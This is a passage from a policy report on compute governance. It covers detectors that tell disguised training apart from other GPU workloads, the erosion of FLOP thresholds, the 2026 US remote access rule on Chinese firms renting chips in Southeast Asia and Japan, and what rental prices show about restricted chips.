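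Overall, the detector correctly told training from other work 98.2% of the time. Against disguises it had not seen, it averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% with the last-round disguises included. Five of the 20 families lowered its detection rate below 90%. The worst result was 43%, for disguises designed with inside knowledge and applied to fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. Such fine-tuning is very different from training a frontier model, so the result matters more for rules on adapting models than for rules on large training runs.

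The detector did best on training that used several GPUs at once, which is the case that matters most. It caught at least 99.6% of this training when it was disguised, because the chips have to exchange data in patterns that are hard to hide. Another reason for optimism is that a model needs about three times as much computation to learn from a piece of text as to process it, and a disguise can spread that work out but not remove it. Some disguises also use extra energy outside the GPU. When Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer at the wall socket, the parts other than the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts under these disguises, compared with 68 to 80 watts for honest AI and scientific work.

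However, the largest machine in the experiments had eight GPUs, while a frontier run uses thousands across many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to be at least as distinctive, but they did not test it. They also used only Nvidia chips and assumed that nobody tampers with the readings. That assumption is reasonable when the provider controls the machine and the customer only runs programs on it, but much less reasonable when the customer controls the operating system or the provider itself is cheating.

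The detector also wrongly flagged about 3% of the honest samples, most of which were about half a minute long. If the same error rates applied to whole jobs and 1 job in 100 was hidden training, a provider checking 10,000 jobs would catch 99 of the 100 hidden ones and wrongly flag about 300 honest ones. Three out of four alarms would then be false. Checking each job for longer should help, unless the same honest job keeps looking suspicious for the same reason.

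Two later studies avoid the problem of tampering by measuring electric current from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a probe to the power supply of one H200, a slightly newer version of the H100, and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. An inspector could use this method without trusting any software on the machine.

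Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the reverse approach, in which the operator declares what the GPU will do, the verifier records what that work looks like, and a monitor flags anything different. The verifier therefore needs no examples of forbidden work and doesn't have to guess how someone will disguise it. On one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the samples of hidden training and caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with the declared work, with a typical delay of three seconds.

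The method depends on an honest initial recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it without any sign of trouble. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor on known training to see whether it raises an alarm, but this simple check doesn't expose every kind of corruption.

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. That rate is low for a single GPU, but it would give a provider with 10,000 GPUs about 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. The provider could monitor only a sample of its chips, or act only when many chips in the same cluster raise an alarm together. Cloud customers also constantly change what they run, so the method looks better suited to inspecting a facility with a few declared uses than to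 screening the customers of an ordinary cloud.

Better classification would do little to enforce the remote access rule, because the limit of 12,000,000 TPP applies whether the customer is training a model or using one. A detector that reports "training" also couldn't check a claim to the exemption for recommender systems, because companies train recommender systems too. These detectors are mainly useful for rules that count training FLOP, but those rules place no duty on compute providers today.

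### What providers could do and what they are doing

The case for relying on providers goes back to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They argue that the records providers already keep are probably enough to recognise large training runs and count the computation in them without looking at a customer's code. But they list resistance to evasion as an open challenge and warn that developers could move to countries with less oversight unless many governments take part.

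Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful. They think a provider might detect side-by-side training from how much data a cluster sends and to which addresses, but that this will be difficult unless providers share information. One run they discuss, which trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and they think developers could probably hide even that pattern. They also judged work on KYC checks and monitoring too slow to keep up with the new training methods.

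These positions are closer than they look. Janet Egan is an author of both papers, and Kryś and colleagues refer readers to an earlier version of Seferis and Fist's work for concrete proposals. Heim and colleagues describe what providers could do with the data they hold, and Kryś and colleagues report that little of this was in place by 2025. Since then, researchers have tested classifiers against deliberate disguise, which strengthens the technical side of the optimists' case. This research doesn't address the lack of shared reporting, and even an accurate classifier cannot add up jobs it has no data on.

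A single provider can still catch a careless developer that places all the pieces of its training run with that provider, much as Anthropic linked false accounts that shared payment methods. A developer that uses several providers in several countries is much less likely to be caught at present.

Kryś and colleagues do not conclude that controls on computing power have stopped mattering. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but it doesn't reduce the number a developer needs. Export controls that limit how many advanced chips a country can obtain would therefore still limit what its companies can train, even if those companies could hide every rental.

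### How better algorithms erode the thresholds

A FLOP threshold is a proxy for a model's likely capability, and it gets less accurate every year because developers learn to get more capability from the same computation. Seferis and Fist use an estimate of about a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. The 758 H100s from the earlier example would need more than ten years for the original run, but less than five months for the equivalent run three years later.

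Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. A provider that watched only for runs above California's threshold would have missed them. Kaplan also writes that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably tell which models have passed a threshold.

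Another developer with the same number of chips could not necessarily have built those models, because Anthropic's methods are partly secret and less skilled developers would need more computation. But methods spread, and a threshold that only just covers the best laboratories today will miss many others once they catch up.

A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold. Seferis and Fist note that their method would still work with different numbers, and they recommend regular reviews. But each reduction also lowers the speed limit in their method, so the screening covers a larger number of honest customers.

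A developer who starts with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may need very little computing because the most expensive part of training is already done. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that removing such a model's safety training is cheap and easy, and it would fall below any threshold meant for large training runs.

The TPP limit, by contrast, will weaken as algorithms improve but not as chips get faster, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. About 300 Blackwell chips, with a TPP of about 40,000 each, reach the limit, compared with 758 H100s. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, 12,000,000 TPP in December 2027 will be as useful to a developer as 36,000,000 is now.

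AI companies are discussing measures that follow capability more closely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but lists drawbacks to using loss as a limit. One weakness is that loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A more basic difficulty is that a compute provider can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but can't measure a model's loss without access to the model or the customer's records.

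## Data centers in third countries

Spreading a job over several small hosts makes sense only for a customer who has to stay under a limit. Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company renting chips abroad had no such limit. It could rent as many as it could pay for from one data center in Malaysia or Japan, in its own name, and train whatever it liked on them. For years this was the easiest way around the chip controls because it required no deception.

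The host had few reasons to object. A Chinese tenant who paid on time was good business, no export rule clearly required the host to turn the tenant away, and American officials could not enter a building in Johor without local permission. Those officials were also short of staff. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, has found the Bureau of Industry and Security already overstretched by hardware exports alone.

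In its guidance of 31 May 2026, the bureau repeated that chips for companies with Chinese headquarters needed a licence. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, a summary for exporters, reports that the bureau also said bona fide data center operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had, as long as they otherwise followed the export rules. A host that had bought its GPUs for customers in general, and then rented a large share of them to a Chinese company, could reasonably take this as permission to continue.

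### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

The largest arrangement with published figures is in Japan. Tan reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At roughly 40,000 TPP per Blackwell chip, that is 600 million TPP, or 50 times the threshold the United States set eleven months later. The deal covers more than six times as many chips as INF Tech had in Jakarta.

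The difference in size matters for what a tenant can do. INF Tech's cluster would need about a year and a half to perform 10^26 FLOP. If Tencent's chips all worked on one job at 40% of full speed, they would get there in about 77 days, which is an ordinary length for a large training run. So a lawful rental in a country allied to the United States was big enough to train a model above California's threshold. (This assumes that the chips sit close together, which the reported terms don't settle.)

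ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the online retailer Alibaba have mostly rented in Southeast Asia. Tan writes that both seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips there to train their most advanced models. There are no comparable chip counts for either company, though ByteDance's H100 lease in Malaysia is described above.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what share of Chinese companies' AI computing is abroad. Such an estimate would be hard to make because the contracts are private and the same chips may serve several tenants. Even a reliable estimate could mislead, because the foreign computing could matter far more than its share of the total. For example, a company might run its everyday services on many weaker chips in China and train its best model on a smaller number of Blackwells in Johor.

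Figures for host countries are easier to find but less precise. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, counts 117 data centers there, with a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

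Many of the buildings in these totals serve American cloud companies, which are putting more than $21 billion into Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, so the totals alone are little guide to how much capacity Chinese customers use. Tan says only that "much" of the region's new capacity will serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it in contracts of five to seven years. When the rule came out, some hosts had therefore already promised chips to Chinese tenants into the 2030s.

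### From Kimi K3 to the remote access rule

In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and accessing them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

The two parts of this accusation differ greatly in legal weight. Shipping the chips to Thailand for Moonshot without a licence would have broken the law, but if a Thai host bought them for its general business and rented Moonshot time on them, probably nobody broke it. Stanciuc, who treats Kimi K3 as evidence of what Chinese firms could do legally, reports that the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. Without published evidence about who bought the chips and for whom, it is impossible to tell which description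 fits.

A few days after the accusation, the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security began a review to list the countries where black markets moved restricted chips into China and the countries where Chinese firms used chips remotely. Remote use was not an offence, so the second list makes more sense as groundwork for a rule than as enforcement work.

At the time, a rule did not seem imminent. The Commerce Department had shelved its own drafts, including one that would have curbed sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Stanciuc also describes doubts about whether the Bureau of Industry and Security could police cloud contracts, given that it had built its powers around the movement of physical goods. The bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that was eventually issued.

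Meanwhile, Nvidia was tightening its own checks. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia builds a white list*, reports that in July it cut its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips by more than half and introduced tougher vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. By early November it had reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, who quotes one reaction as "It will definitely hurt business".

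The 51% test was still looser than the rule that the government released less than two weeks later. A host with 10,000 Blackwell chips could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and passed the test, if every customer paid the same price. Those 4,900 chips total about 196 million TPP, roughly 16 times the later rule's limit.

On 12 November, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed people, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving Nvidia capacity overseas and that other companies had contacted data center operators about doing so. Smaller labs were considering the same in Southeast Asia. The companies' immediate worry was that Washington would act in response to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned that month after admitting an affair with a former executive of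 Megaspeed.

It did act four days later, and a reservation made in that rush was probably not worth much. The 90-day grace period covers only rentals that had already begun, so a contract signed on 13 November for chips the host had not yet bought would not qualify. Even a tenant who started using the chips at once gained only three months of certainty, which is enough for one training run but a poor return on a five-year lease.

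### The first two weeks

Investors reacted before anyone had applied for a licence. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings, one of several Malaysian companies that investors link to data centers, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November. That was an intraday low, so it is better evidence of investors' alarm than of damage.

The governments most affected did not publicly defy the rule. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson said on 16 November that the country did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. Singapore was also talking to US officials about the details. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes officials there as still assessing the impact. Malaysia's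 trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data center operators should comply.

After the United States put Megaspeed companies on the Entity List on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data centers not to host the seven newly listed companies, lease space to them or provide services to them. On this point Malaysia went further than American law, which does not clearly stop anyone from renting computing power to a listed company.

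By 26 November, Nvidia had reportedly blocked shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) attributes this to sources who told the Financial Times that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, adds that the news came in the week that Nvidia reinstated Huang. A pause like this affects every customer in those countries, including honest ones, and is better evidence of a supplier's caution than of where the limits will settle.

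Hosts began looking for other tenants. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that the chief executive of Liquid Compute told Bloomberg Asian data centers were "trying to broker it into the US", meaning they wanted to rent their chips to American customers. Lenders also became more selective. The head of a property consultancy told Mustaffa that capital had not left Johor, but that projects that relied heavily on Chinese customers, or had no clear way to comply, could have trouble raising money.

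In the same article, an unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project was more pessimistic, saying that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He also said that operators may have booked large amounts of electricity in advance, with half of that capacity reserved for Chinese clients. His estimate therefore seems to assume that all the Chinese demand disappears, and it is best read as an upper limit. He added that operators sometimes book more power than they expect to use, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for leaving it unused, so some of this capacity might never have been built whatever the rules were.

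Other hosts have less business to lose from screening. Industry sources told Mustaffa that Malaysian data centers also run ordinary cloud services for social media and online shops. Some of that work may fall under the exemption for recommender systems.

### The law follows the chip

The United States can claim authority over an Indonesian company that rents machines in Jakarta to a customer in Shanghai because US export law covers the machines. That law applies to American goods anywhere in the world, even after they have been resold. It also applies to many goods made elsewhere with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. This is how the United States controls Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company manufactures them.

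Morrison Foerster points out that the remote access rule keeps the worldwide scope of that provision for advanced chips. The rule also removes an exemption, found elsewhere in export law, for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

The host's nationality therefore makes almost no difference to whether it needs a licence to serve a big Chinese tenant. In Indonesia, a data center full of Nvidia chips needs one whether its owner is Indonesian or American. Nationality matters only for the separate requirement on the five named countries. An American owner can bring new chips into Indonesia without a country licence, provided the exporter files its reports, but it still needs a licence to rent them to Tencent on a large scale.

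A host that uses no American technology is outside the rule. In practice this means a host with Chinese chips, which can still expose it to American law. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in breach of US export controls, and that companies using them could face penalties. It is hard to say how seriously a data center in Malaysia takes that warning.

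### What a host risks by carrying on

Suppose a Thai company bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents all of them to a Chinese lab. The chips are already installed and paid for. The US government cannot switch them off, and the Thai company has no plans to export anything.

The rule requires a licence for a change of use after the original sale, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expects the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to obtain it. But the Thai company's tenant was there before the rule, so there has been no change of use. The rule instead sets a 90-day deadline for such hosts, 17 February 2027, after which those without a licence "face future export restrictions".

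The threat to the host is mainly that it won't be able to buy American chips in the future. The rule mentions Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies involved in evasion, and either could also cut off spare parts and support. Whether a host complies will depend largely on how much it needs future chips, parts and support. A company that plans to double in size every year needs to keep buying from Nvidia, but one with a single finished building, a reliable tenant and five years left on the lease might decide to collect the rent until the chips wear out and then leave the business.

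Most hosts are probably more like the growing company than the finished one, since the region's data center industry has been expanding fast. Tan cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's co-location market, in which data centers rent out space, power and cooling for other people's servers, will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. But a determined tenant would look for the hosts for whom the threat is weakest, and an owner willing to sacrifice one company can start another for the next building.

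A host that wants to resist can also cite the bureau's old position on cloud services to argue that its earlier rental was not an export. But it would be taking a risk if it tested this argument in an American court while waiting for its next shipment. Nvidia can drop a customer without proving anything, and for a host that wants more chips, remaining a customer matters at least as much as the law.

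### Where the demand can go

Chinese companies that lose a foreign rental still want the computing power. The table compares the main legal positions, as of early December 2026, for a small cluster of 200 Blackwell chips (8 million TPP) and a large one of 5,000 (200 million TPP). It assumes that the host bought or buys the chips for its customers in general and has no other tenants from restricted countries.

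| Where the chips are | 200 Blackwell chips | 5,000 Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| New chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the company receiving them is American or has an American parent | Licence |
| New chips in Japan | No licence | Licence |
| American chips already installed in a foreign data center | No licence | Licence, by 17 February 2027 if the rental began before the rule |
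| Chips in the United States | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese chips abroad | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

The United States is the only place where a Chinese company can still rent thousands of American chips without anyone needing an export licence, because chips that stay there aren't exported. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to turn to American ones, and the rule now restricts only foreign data centers.

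Chinese companies have had this option all along and seem to have used it less, though information is scarce. Tan thinks this is because they would rather not train their models where American intelligence agencies have the most legal power to monitor them. American providers may also be wary. No law forbids them from renting 5,000 GPUs to Alibaba, but a provider that did so this winter would probably receive a letter from Congress about it.

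The same shift could also happen indirectly. If American customers take over the chips that Asian hosts are now trying to rent out, they will need fewer chips in the United States. Chinese companies could then rent the freed chips, in Virginia for example, without having planned the shift. There is no evidence of this so far, but the rule would not prevent it. The Remote Access Security Act would give the government power to close this gap, if the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends.

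A large customer gains nothing by moving from Malaysia to Japan, because the threshold applies worldwide. Tencent's Japanese provider faces the same February deadline as a host in Johor, Malaysia. Some other obvious destinations are worse than Japan. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, which have included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

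Moving from a listed country to an unlisted one helps only customers who hide who they are. A new shipment of chips to Malaysia, which is listed, now normally requires a licence application, so an official reviews who will use the chips before they leave. A shipment to Japan, which is unlisted, needs a licence only if somebody in the supply chain knows, or ought to know, that it is meant for a restricted customer. A front company that deceives a host in an unlisted country therefore avoids the official review. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting colleagues, and would presumably do so if an unlisted country suddenly started importing far more chips than its own companies could use, but those chips would already have arrived.

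A data center can hold about 300 Blackwell chips without exceeding the threshold, so Tencent would need 50 unlinked sites to replace its 15,000. Training a frontier model across that many scattered sites would be slow and expensive, but using them to serve a finished model to customers outside China would only be inconvenient, since each site can run its own copy. The bureau says it wants to prevent both uses, but the threshold is considerably better at preventing training.

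A host could fill its racks with Huawei chips and rent them to anyone, but the chips are hard to get. In May 2026 Tan described a severe near-term shortage of Chinese AI chips available for export.

A Chinese customer would also have little reason to rent Huawei chips in Malaysia. It rents abroad to use chips it can't buy in China, and it can buy Huawei's there, where no foreign government can interfere. If the rule pushes Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, most of that shift will happen inside China. Foreign hosts' use of Chinese chips matters more for their other customers, and for whether Nvidia keeps those markets in the long run.

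Stanciuc notes that President Trump has cleared exports to China of the H200, which is older and weaker than the Blackwell chips. Some companies that lose access to rented chips may buy H200s instead, if Beijing lets them. Tan describes Beijing's response to the offer as lukewarm, and reports that the government has required technology companies to use more Chinese chips and was considering limits on imports.

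Other hosts may sell their chips on the black market. According to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), thousands of Nvidia's B300s went up for sale after the rule came out. GPU Mart attributed a surge in its B300 sales to the rule, and a vendor in Shenzhen said that he sold to Russians and Iranians as well. Chip sellers have an interest in making sales sound strong, and it isn't clear how many of these B300s came from hosts that had lost their tenants. Still, a host with empty racks and a loan to repay could plausibly be tempted to sell. If its chips end up in Shenzhen, that is worse for the United States than if the host had rented them out, because no provider can then cut off access to them.

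### Whether the rule was a good idea

Tan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment six months before the rule, gives the best-developed account of both sides. Supporters of restricting remote access argue that it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip but let somebody use the same chip over the internet. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Supporters add that renting lets Chinese companies use American hardware to compete with American AI developers. They also expect licences for physical chips to become a stronger bargaining tool once China has no easy alternative.

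It is now harder to argue that individual renters have too few chips to matter, which seemed the best objection in May. Some analysts raised it then, usually citing INF Tech's 2,300 chips, but Tencent already had 15,000 under contract. Two months later, Moonshot released a model close to the American frontier, although how Moonshot got its chips is still disputed.

Another objection is that the United States could use this measure only once, and should have saved it until Chinese AI was more threatening. The objection has some merit, but the rule gives up less bargaining power than a ban would have. The bureau decides applications case by case, so it can still bargain over whether Tencent gets its chips. The United States has, however, lost the chance to surprise anyone, because a prudent Chinese company will now assume that any foreign rental could end within 90 days.

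Tan also warned that China might retaliate and might make its own chips sooner. In 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List. Partly in response, China imposed sweeping export restrictions on rare earths, and the two governments then suspended both measures. China could impose such restrictions again, because it makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. The worry about self-sufficiency seems weaker. Beijing was already telling its companies to use Chinese chips, and the shortage of those chips suggests that factory capacity, rather than demand, limits how many China makes.

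Industry complains about losing customers, since providers have to pay to check people and then turn some of them away. Nvidia argues more broadly that developers who use American chips become dependent on American technology, so driving them out helps its Chinese rivals. This argument mostly doesn't hold in the short run, because Chinese chips are scarce and a Malaysian host that gives up Nvidia has nobody else to buy from in bulk. It is a serious argument over five to seven years, the length of the leases that hosts were signing.

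Host countries lose revenue and must accept American authority over data centers on their soil. Tan expected sharp diplomatic objections, particularly from Southeast Asia. The first public responses were mild, which is not surprising given the rule's threats against countries that tolerate evasion. The United States is also Malaysia's largest foreign investor, at about RM60 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about RM38 billion from China.

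Host governments may be less content with the controls than their mild statements suggest. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg shortly before the rule came out that tighter controls would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centers across the region, with Malaysia hit hardest. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, includes his remarks and reports that on 12 November Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of high-performance chips. Such a law could help screening more than another American threat would, because a Malaysian inspector can enter a data center in Johor and ask who is using the machines.

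## What rental prices for restricted chips show

If export controls and customer screening work, a Chinese company should have to pay more for Nvidia's chips than an unrestricted customer does, because somebody has to cover the smuggler's margin, the reseller's cut or the upkeep of a front company. Rental prices are a convenient place to look for this extra cost, since providers everywhere sell roughly the same thing, one GPU for one hour. The extra cost can be written as a premium:

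premium = restricted price / open price − 1

The restricted price is what a barred customer pays to rent a chip, and the open price is what an unrestricted customer pays for the same chip on the same terms. The premium is the difference between them as a percentage of the open price. If an H100 rents for $3.50 an hour in Shanghai and $2.50 in Texas, the premium is 3.50 / 2.50 − 1 = 0.4, or 40%. A barred customer renting 1,000 GPUs for 90 days would then pay about $2.2 million extra. If the premium is negative, the barred customer pays less.

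### Whose prices these are

A Chinese company can rent a restricted chip from a provider in China or from one abroad. Nearly all the published prices that Chinese companies pay for these chips come from inside China, and none show what a front company pays in Malaysia. Providers in China have no reason to turn Chinese customers away, so their prices mostly reflect how hard it is to get chips into the country.

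Prices in the two markets are connected because companies in China can choose to rent at home or abroad. If renting abroad under a false name cost only 10% more than an honest rental, few companies would pay 50% more in Shanghai. A high premium in China therefore suggests that renting abroad is expensive or difficult too. We can learn very little about screening from a low premium, since a company that can rent cheaply at home has no need to deceive a foreign provider.

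Until 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad openly and, for the most part, legally. That option should have kept Chinese rental prices fairly close to foreign ones, regardless of how well the controls on the chips themselves were working.

### Cheaper in China in 2024

In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's A100 chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, although export controls should have made them more expensive there. Four small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while small American clouds charged about $10, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. The Chinese price works out to about $0.75 per GPU, 40% less than the American price of $1.25. The Financial Times took the availability of these chips as a sign of widespread smuggling and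 a busy resale market.

The comparison is fairly good because it covers the same chip and small providers on both sides, though the contract lengths are unknown. But the A100 is a poor test of smuggling, because Chinese companies could buy it legally until 2022, and an owner who has already paid for a chip will rent it out for whatever it can get. TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024) notes that the Chinese providers had also obtained H100s. An H100 offered for rent in China, at any price, is much better evidence that chips are getting past the controls.

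Not every Chinese customer got the low price. SUSTech, the Shenzhen university that rented through a reseller, paid about $1.17 per A100 per hour, only 6% below the American price.

Even free electricity would explain only about a fifth of the 50-cent difference. An eight-A100 server draws up to about 6.5 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power for one GPU costs about 8 cents an hour, or 10 cents with cooling.

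Subsidies are harder to rule out. A Financial Times article copied on TechPowerUp describes computing vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000 for Chinese start-ups that train language models. A voucher lowers what the start-up pays but not necessarily the advertised price, and the added demand may even raise that price. The advertised price can therefore be at a premium while a subsidised company effectively rents at a discount.

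### Chinese prices in 2026

Price data from China improved a great deal in 2026, when Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), which reports metal prices, started covering GPUs. In July, SMM launched a daily spot index that draws on both transactions and public listings.

SMM's news items give rents in yuan per month per "unit". A unit must be a server with eight GPUs, because otherwise a single H100 would rent for about $15 an hour. The dollar figures below assume eight GPUs per unit, 7 yuan to the dollar and 730 hours in a month.

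In the first week of August, a data center in Zhejiang offered an H100 server at 76,000 yuan a month with a one-year minimum, or $1.86 per GPU per hour. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) also reports that an H200 server rented for 140,000 yuan a month, or $3.42 per GPU per hour, up from 120,000–135,000 yuan shortly before. An SMM headline on 3 August listed a larger offer of 128 H200 servers (1,024 GPUs) in eastern China at 120,000 yuan a month per server on a three-year contract, or $2.94 per GPU per hour.

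*算力租赁量价齐升 估值重估窗口已开启* (2026), a market report on the Chinese financial site 中财网, gives an open-market price of $2.40 an hour for a one-year H100 contract in July. The Zhejiang server's price is 23% lower. This is the closest comparison available for 2026, since the chip and contract length match and the dates are only weeks apart, but it is based on a single leftover server.

In the Chinese quotes, the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory, cost 84% more than the H100. At Nebius, a large neocloud, it cost 17% more in August, at $4.50 an hour compared with $3.85, according to a price list reproduced by 赵 in *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*. Either the Zhejiang server was unusually cheap or H200s were unusually scarce in China.

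Whether Chinese H200 customers paid more or less than foreign ones depends on the length of the contract, which SMM's report doesn't give. The Chinese rent was 24% below Nebius's price, but Nebius's price was for renting on demand, which normally costs more than a long contract. If a one-year H200 contract abroad also cost 17% more than an H100 one, it would have been about $2.81 an hour, and the Chinese rent was 22% above that. The one-year comparison is probably more accurate, because Huxiu's *AI算力租赁进入卖方市场 高端GPU供不应求* (2026) reports that customers in China had to sign for one to three years to get high-end GPUs.

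| Date | Chip and terms | In China, per GPU-hour | Elsewhere, per GPU-hour | Premium | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | A100 | $0.75 | $1.25 | −40% | Contract lengths unknown |
| July–August 2026 | H100, one year | $1.86 | $2.40 | −23% | One Chinese server |
| August 2026 | H200, against on-demand price | $3.42 | $4.50 | −24% | Chinese customer probably had to commit for longer |
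| August 2026 | H200, against one-year price | $3.42 | $2.81 | +22% | Foreign price is an estimate |

So it isn't clear whether the premium in 2026 was positive or negative, but the figures make it unlikely that a Chinese customer who wanted one server of this generation had to pay two or three times the foreign price.

SMM also publishes a composite index, which Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* reports was 16.535 yuan, or about $2.36, per GPU-hour on 20 November, the day after the remote access rule took effect. This can't be used as the price of restricted chips, because it averages the prices of several chips, converted into H100 equivalents, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, which Chinese companies can rent without evading screening. According to SMM's method, the index also includes value-added tax, which American rental prices usually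 leave out.

### How the choice of open price changes the answer

The price on the open market is uncertain too. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price is 29% higher, so a researcher who compared a Chinese listing with foreign transactions could find a premium of that size where none exists.

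Prices have also changed too fast for old figures to be a reliable comparison. gmt8press, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The August quote from Zhejiang is 9% above the October price, 23% below the July price and 52% below Nebius's on-demand rate.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise in GPU rents to a surge in demand for AI services and to AI companies that had raised money and wanted GPUs. A worldwide shortage like this raises the restricted and open prices together, so it should mostly cancel out of the premium unless the two prices are for different types of contract. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports data from Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU rents, showing that between May and November 2026 the spot price of a B200 rose by 28%, but the price of a 24-month contract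 rose by only 14%. If Chinese spot rents and foreign 24-month rents had been equal in May and had each followed these trends, the apparent premium in November would have been 1.28 / 1.14 − 1, or 12%, without any change in the controls.

Unrestricted customers also sometimes pay more than the list price. When Nebius auctioned scarce Blackwell capacity, customers bid 15% to 20% above its previous top price. A Chinese company that pays 20% over list may be responding only to a general shortage of GPUs.

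### Resale prices

Black-market prices for whole machines look more dramatic. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that the price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. The report came ten days before the rule took effect, so the surge can't be a direct effect of the rule.

The black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack is also hard to turn into a premium without knowing how many chips the rack holds. It works out at about $39,000 a chip if there are 72 and $87,500 if there are 32. UOB Private Bank's *Compute is revenue* gives about $35,000 as the ordinary price of a B200, the slightly older model, in mid-2026, so the premium could be anything from 11% to 150%. The higher end seems more likely, because Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of its 72-chip racks in 2025, and a surging black-market price for 72 newer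 chips should not be lower than that.

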